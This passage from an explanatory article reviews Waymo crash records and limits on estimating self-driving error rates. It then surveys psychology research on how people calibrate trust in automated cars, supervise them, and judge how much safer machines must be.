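Collisions give a different picture of Waymo's driving. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) draws on one writer's reading of the company's reports of 78 crashes that involved its driverless cars between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 and caused an injury or set off an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
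| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another vehicle or a bicycle hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility was mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, so it could hardly have done anything differently. Only one of the 78 crashes, the Santa Monica collision described earlier, involved a moving Waymo hitting somebody or something in circumstances where the writers thought it might bear some responsibility.

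Most of Waymo's likely mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 m past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles drove around it in the next two minutes. A fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, so anyone who judged responsibility by which vehicles collided would have missed its part in the crash.

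Stopping can also be the wrong response after a collision. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked, ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. A Cruise car in San Francisco had made the opposite mistake in 2023. It stopped on top of a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. A rule to always stay put would have helped her but harmed the teenager. To choose correctly, the car has to detect that someone is underneath it and where.

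The review's main finding is that other vehicles usually hit the Waymo, which fits the low rates of injury crashes discussed in the previous section. But a driver can have a history of being hit and still be dangerous. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle had struck the Uber in 33 of them, or 89%, which is close to the 92% for Waymo in the table. Nobody could have predicted from that record that the software would fail to recognise a woman crossing the road. Uber's cars had employees who could intervene, so the two records aren't equivalent. Even so, the share of crashes in which a car is the one struck is weak evidence of its safety without the number of crashes per mile.

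The review also depends on Waymo's descriptions, which one person sorted. He included only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. The school-bus violations occurred during the same months but are not among the 78 crashes because, as far as anyone has reported, none led to a collision.

### How often such errors happen

A single well-documented case can prove that a kind of failure is possible and suggest what to test for. To learn how common the failure is, investigators also need to know how often drivers met the same situation and handled it correctly. If Waymo's cars had met 1,000 stopped school buses in Austin by the time of the 20th citation, they would have failed at 2% of them. If they had met 20,000, the figure would be 0.1%.

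Koopman roughly calculates that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He also points out that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, but a fleet encounters far more buses than one person does, so comparing their totals isn't fair. A fair comparison would use violations per bus encountered, which requires similar counts of encounters for both. The January incident can't be used to estimate that rate for human drivers. Five of them passed that bus, but the NTSB chose to investigate it because a Waymo had passed too, not because it represented ordinary traffic.

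Cases are also reported unevenly. Koopman explains that Austin's reports came mainly from cameras on its school buses, while Atlanta's depended on someone happening to see the violation. The counts, twenty in Austin and six in Atlanta, therefore don't show that the cars behaved worse in Austin. Human drivers' mistakes are even less visible when no collision follows, because no company keeps a recording of them and federal investigators rarely ask about them.

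The same gap makes it hard to judge Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March. Schools were closed for part of that time, and many buses have no camera to record a violation. If Waymo could show that its cars had met 3,000 stopped buses since then without passing one illegally, the zero-event bound would put their violation rate at no more than about one in 1,000. NHTSA could then compare that rate with the rate before the repair and the rate for human drivers on the same routes.

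## Experiments and surveys on how people place their trust

Passengers have to decide whether to rely on a self-driving car long before anyone has measured how often it commits traffic violations. Owners of cars with driver assistance face the same decision whenever they choose between watching the road and looking at a phone. Psychologists study these choices on test tracks, in simulators and in surveys to find out whether people trust a car more when it is more reliable.

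### Asking people and watching them

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Some experimenters have people rate their trust from 0% to 100% during a simulated drive, while others use questionnaires with several statements. Wording can distort the answers. According to *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), critics of one questionnaire object that it implies a machine might deceive people, so it may partly measure how human the machine seems.

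*Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can't observe trust directly, only its effects on behaviour, such as reliance. Experimenters therefore don't just ask drivers to rate their trust, but also record where they look, how much of another task they do and how quickly they take over. Ratings and behaviour often agree. In *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues), drivers solved about 0.6 more visual puzzles per minute, while the car drove itself, for each ten-point rise in trust.

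The Korean experiment in *From Overtrust to Distrust* produced a similar result with 26 students, who tapped targets on a tablet until the car signaled them to take over. Those with higher trust hit more targets but weren't measurably slower to take over, although a modest delay could go undetected in so small a group. Students who started with low trust reported more trust after the first takeover. Part of that rise may be statistical, because people selected for a low first score tend to score higher the next time. All the students received the same four takeover requests, so the experiment can't show whether trust would have fallen with a less reliable car.

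### Right on average, wrong on every road

To test calibration, researchers need to compare trust with reliability in several situations. In the invented example below, a car with driver assistance encounters 100 scenes in each of four situations. Trust is the number of those scenes the driver expects the car to handle without help.

| Situation | Scenes the car handles | Even trust | Discerning trust | Reversed trust |
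|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, clear | 99 | 90 | 97 | 80 |
| City, daylight | 95 | 90 | 92 | 86 |
| Motorway, fog | 86 | 90 | 81 | 95 |
| City, dusk in rain | 80 | 90 | 74 | 99 |
| Average | 90 | 90 | 86 | 90 |

The drivers with even and reversed trust have exactly the right average trust, but their trust is wrong in every row. Suppose each driver watches the road closely only in situations where they expect the car to handle fewer than 88 scenes. The car fails 40 times in total. The driver with even trust never watches closely and so is unprepared for all 40 failures. The driver with reversed trust is unprepared for 34, and the discerning driver for only six, despite having an average trust that is four points too low.

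Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how well trust follows differences in a system's capability, and "specificity" to mean how well it distinguishes between parts of the system, such as lane keeping and emergency braking. An average trust rating does not measure either of these.

Reversed trust is more plausible than it seems. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study in which 40% of participants agreed beforehand that they would hand over the driving in bad weather. But fog and rain also degrade a car's sensors. Handing over could still be sensible if the car copes with fog better than the person does, but few people have evidence of that.

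Only varied experience improves resolution. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the number of different situations a driver has seen the system handle, rather than by hours or distance. A driver who has used lane keeping for 10,000 miles on motorways has little basis for trusting it on a wet city street.

### How trust grows and what a fault does to it

Psychologists at Ulm University in Germany tracked people's trust in an automated car through two simulated motorway drives, using a scale from 1 to 7. When nothing went wrong, trust rose steadily, from 4.9 to 5.7 in the first experiment. A request for the driver to take over lowered trust for a short time, from about 5.5 to 5.3, although the car was working as designed. People seem to trust a car less when it signals its limits, at least for a few minutes.

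For some participants, the car also malfunctioned, then slowed and stopped at the roadside. In the second experiment, the researchers had told one group beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the sensors and make the car stop this way.

| Group | Before the fault | Just after it | After one more overtaking manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
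| First experiment, no explanation | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment, no explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, explanation | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The explanation seems to have prevented the drop without lowering trust at the start. The informed group had also rehearsed a malfunction during practice, but that alone probably doesn't account for the result, because participants in the first experiment had rehearsed one too, without hearing the reason for it, and their trust still fell. However, each group had only 11 to 16 people.

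Whether trust should have recovered so fast depends on what people were trusting the car to do. A fault during a 23-mile drive is strong evidence that the car will often interrupt a journey, but also some evidence that it stops safely when it fails. The questionnaire measured trust as a single quantity, so it can't show whether people were thinking of the car's reliability or its safety.

Trust fell much further in the experiment by Correa-Jullian and colleagues, in which the car repeatedly began to follow another vehicle too closely. Fifty people aged 19 to 39 completed four drives each, two with an on-screen warning to brake and two without. Trust in the car averaged 4.66 out of 7 with the warning and 3.90 without it. Heavier traffic lowered trust only when there was a warning.

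The share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the drives to 28% afterwards. A large fall was reasonable, because the car had failed in every drive. But the question was about automated vehicles in general, and participants had learned about one simulated car with a fault that the researchers had added, so their answers suggest low specificity. The paper reports no reaction times or crash rates, so it doesn't establish that the drop in trust made anyone safer.

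### Reliability, wording and kinds of error

Li, Ye and colleagues, in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, varied the reliability of a simulated car's suggestions. Their 30 participants approached a foggy junction, where the car suggested either braking or driving on. They had seven seconds to accept or overrule each suggestion. Each person made 16 such drives, with suggestions that were right always, 75% of the time or half the time.

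| Suggestions that were right | Suggestions followed | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Awareness of the scene, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.05 | 2.74 |
| 75% | 76% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| 50% | 52% | 3.09 | 3.26 |

People followed the car's suggestions almost exactly as often as the suggestions were right. They also made the correct choice in 98% of drives, so they must have overruled nearly all the wrong suggestions rather than rejecting suggestions at random. They could check the suggestions themselves because they could see an obstacle 130 m away through the fog. Drivers can't check advice this way when it concerns a child hidden behind a van.

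The trust ratings are harder to interpret. Advice no better than a coin toss still scored 3.09, just above the middle of the scale, but that rating doesn't correspond to any percentage, so nobody can say whether it was too high. Researchers can use a scale like this to test whether trust changes with reliability, but not whether people trust the advice as much as its reliability warrants.

Participants rated their own awareness lower when the system was more reliable. Consistent with this, one participant in the group with the most reliable system said she had virtually stopped observing the road by the last few drives. Before each drive, participants also read a description of the system, worded as a chance of either success or failure, but the wording made no significant difference. Because the description also reflected the system's reliability, some of the effect on trust may come from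 reading it rather than from experience.

False alarms can lead people to ignore warnings, while misses may keep them from relaxing when the system is silent. Li and colleagues report slightly higher trust in false-alarm events than in miss events (3.57 against 3.46). But their published test statistic implies that chance alone would produce such a gap about 9% of the time, not less than 5% as they state. Their paper also contradicts itself about which kind of event included a pedestrian. The experiment therefore can't settle which error harms trust more.

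### What people think a machine can read

When people have never seen a system fail, they may judge it by their own abilities. Garcia and colleagues, whose altered road signs are described in an earlier section, asked 166 people online to rate how well they and "current AI technology" could identify each sign. On a scale from 1 to 7, the combined ratings averaged 6.16 for both untouched signs and signs with faint noise, and 6.15 for signs with visible marks. Only signs scrambled into random pixels scored low, at 2.54. People rated the machine slightly below themselves overall, but the gap didn't depend significantly on how the sign had been altered.

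Participants also expected a machine to be better at reading signs that mattered more for safety. They expected the same of themselves, perhaps because they see stop signs more often than roundabout signs. A network's training doesn't give stop signs extra weight unless its designers build that in.

These answers suggest that people expect a machine to have difficulty with the same things they do. For the faint noise, this is hardly a failure of judgment, since participants weren't told that the images were altered and most probably couldn't tell. The marked signs are better evidence of over-trust, but measuring how much people overestimate a real car would require testing the software.

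### Showing drivers how sure the machine is

A car could improve a driver's resolution by displaying its own uncertainty. Kunze and colleagues tested this with 34 people in a simulator. The car drove at 70 mph for 20 minutes while the fog varied. Half the participants saw a stylised heartbeat that quickened from 50 to 140 beats a minute as visibility fell. At the end, in the thickest fog, the car prompted them all to take over, with seven seconds left before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

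Everyone could see the fog, but only the people with the display trusted the car less when the fog thickened. They also did fewer puzzles in fog and spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road. The people without the display behaved much like the driver with even trust in the earlier table.

People with the display also took over more safely. At the most dangerous moment, they were 2.8 seconds from a collision on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for people without it, and they swerved less sharply. They didn't respond significantly faster (2.1 seconds compared with 2.4), so the benefit probably came from already knowing what was around them.

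People spent about 12% of their viewing time before the takeover looking at the display. With the display, they also reported more effort and solved fewer puzzles, even in clear weather. Kunze and colleagues suggest using signals that people can notice without looking straight at them.

Earlier experiments reached different conclusions about trust. In 2013 Johanna Beller and colleagues showed drivers a face with an uncertain expression when the car's uncertainty was high, which left more time before a collision. In the same year Tove Helldin and colleagues used a row of seven bars. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer but took over faster. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the face raised trust and the bars lowered it. It also describes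 a 2022 experiment in which bars and percentages lowered trust and made people take longer to interact with the system. None of these changes is good or bad in itself, since a display should lower trust in a weak system.

Jansen and colleagues tracked trust over several days by showing fifty Americans videos of drives through a German city, which they presented as rides in an automated vehicle. A display generated by real neural networks coloured in the road users and marked which pedestrians seemed likely to cross, and the networks' mistakes were visible. Average trust rose from 3.4 out of 5 on the first day to 3.9 on the third. But the study had no group without the display, and every ride ended safely, so trust may have risen because of the display, or in spite of it because nothing went wrong.

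All these displays depend on an accurate estimate of the machine's uncertainty. In Kunze's simulator, the display showed its highest warning exactly when the car failed. A real detector can be wrong about an unfamiliar object while reporting high confidence, and a calm heartbeat on the display would then encourage the driver to look away when attention is most needed.

### Supervising a car that seldom fails

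Supervising a machine gets harder as the machine gets better. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error per 1,000 scenes and its driver catches 95% of them, so one error gets through per 20,000 scenes. If engineers make the car ten times more reliable, but the driver now catches only half the errors because they are so rare, one error still gets through per 20,000 scenes.

Watching the road isn't always enough to prevent a crash either. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars published experiments in which people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. The researchers explained the system's limits, and reminders kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the system didn't avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking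 at it.

These drivers apparently saw the object and expected the car to deal with it. With 76 people, the true share could be from about 18% to 39%. Drivers on a test track may also assume that the experimenters won't let them get hurt, so the share could be lower on a public road. Even so, the result shows a weakness in cameras that monitor a driver's eyes, which can detect someone reading a phone but not someone who watches a hazard approach and waits for the car to brake.

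In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how people take over from automated driving, as in a Level 3 car, and found an average response time of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 70 mph covers 85 m in that time. People took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and less time when the situation was urgent or they had taken over before. These times are usually measured only until the driver first touches the wheel or pedals, when the driver may not yet understand the scene. A driver who gets two or three seconds' warning of a child would therefore be a poor safeguard.

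### When two judges do better than the best one

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. It tended to beat both when the person was the stronger judge, and to do worse than the machine alone when the machine was stronger. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks.

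A person working with a machine can do better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. Suppose a machine judges 95 of 100 scenes correctly and a person 85. Both are right in 81 scenes, only the machine in 14, only the person in four, and neither in one. If the person makes the final decision and chooses correctly in 60% of the 18 scenes where they disagree, the pair gets about 92 scenes right. To match the machine, the person would have to choose correctly in 14 of those 18 scenes, or 78%.

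The fact that people and machines make different errors therefore helps only if someone can tell which of them is right. Li's participants could tell because they saw the junction for themselves. In Austin, a Waymo was correctly waiting for a school bus when the remote assistant, who could not or did not tell that the car was right, told it that the bus had no active signals. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people considered a machine's advice rather than supervising a moving car, so the loss may be larger or smaller on the road. A supervising driver also has to notice the disagreement in the first place.

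### Why one error can cost a machine so much trust

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a person's or a statistical model's forecasts of outcomes such as how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even though it was more accurate than the human forecasters. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion".

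Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite preference in 2019. Their participants estimated quantities, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from people. The effect was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security experts discounted the algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate.

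The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and many of Dietvorst's were also happy to use the model until they had seen it perform. People seem to start with high expectations of machines and lower them sharply after an error. The drivers in Ulm did the same but soon recovered their trust, perhaps because the fault did no harm and the car then drove perfectly. A forecasting model can't perform perfectly after an error, since almost every forecast is a little wrong.

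Judging a machine more harshly for one error is sometimes reasonable, because its whole fleet shares the same software faults. But this justifies lower trust only where the fault applies, and only until engineers have shown that they fixed it. It doesn't justify switching to a human driver who makes more errors.

### How much safer people want machines to be

Most US drivers remain wary of self-driving vehicles. In an early 2025 survey by AAA, the US motoring organisation, 13% said they would trust one, up from 9% a year earlier, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. The survey predates most of the miles in Waymo's current record, so attitudes may have changed. The wording of the question also affects the answers. The 74% who said, before the Correa-Jullian experiment, that they would feel safe were young volunteers responding to a differently worded statement. Neither the AAA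 question nor that statement named a company, a city or a type of road, so the answers can't show whether people trust any particular service too little.

In China, Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) studied how safe self-driving cars would have to be for people to accept them. They told 499 people about traffic risks of different sizes and asked whether each was acceptable. Some people judged human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. The researchers compared the levels of risk that the same share of each group accepted, and found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about 100 times lower than the current one.

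Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would make its cars about 5.6 times as safe by that measure, just enough to pass the first test but far short of the second. Under the less favourable San Francisco benchmark discussed earlier, they would be about 3.4 times as safe. Liu's respondents weren't judging Waymo, and people in Phoenix may have different standards.

### Bias or reasonable caution

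In three studies with 4,566 people, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found that many wouldn't ride in a self-driving car unless it was extremely safe. They attributed this to bias, partly algorithm aversion and partly people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who believes they drive much more safely than average sees little benefit in a car that is only somewhat safer than average. The researchers tried to correct these beliefs but found them hard to change.

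Many sober, attentive people really do crash less often than average, even though earlier experiments showed that drivers overrate their skill at spotting hazards. For a driver whose crash rate is half the average, a car 20% safer than average would raise the risk of a crash by 60%, and a car would have to be twice as safe as average just to match the driver. If the driver also thinks the car's published crash rate could be too low by a factor of two, the car would have to look four times as safe as average. Liu's respondents wanted close to that, and a driver could reach that figure without bias. This reasoning can't explain a demand for a car 100 times as safe, and it can't apply to everyone, because not everyone's crash rate is half the average.

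People may also object to risks that others impose on them. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones. Pedestrians don't choose to share a street with driverless taxis or with drunk drivers, so the fact that a risk is imposed can't by itself justify a stricter standard for machines. The better argument is that the risk from machines is less well understood. Psychologists led by Paul Slovic found that people worry more about unfamiliar hazards, and that an accident with a new technology alarms them partly because it may be a sign of worse to come. That concern is sensible for driverless cars, because a fault in one car's software may be present in every car that runs it.

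Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the alternative to the automated car and the evidence of its safety. If people demand extra safety because they think highly of their own driving, they should demand less when the alternative is a stranger's taxi. If uncertainty is the reason, their demands should shrink as the safety record grows longer and independent analysts confirm it. Demands that persisted through both changes would more likely reflect aversion to machines or an objection to the companies that run them.

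How safe an automated car needs to be also depends on who is deciding. A careful driver can reasonably refuse to hand over the wheel to a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. A city that applied the same standard to a taxi fleet would keep human drivers on its streets, including drunk and distracted ones. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled the effects of introducing automated cars in the United States at different levels of safety. They found that allowing the cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers would, in most scenarios, save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Their model assumed that the cars would keep improving and that people would use them, though one widely reported crash could put people off.
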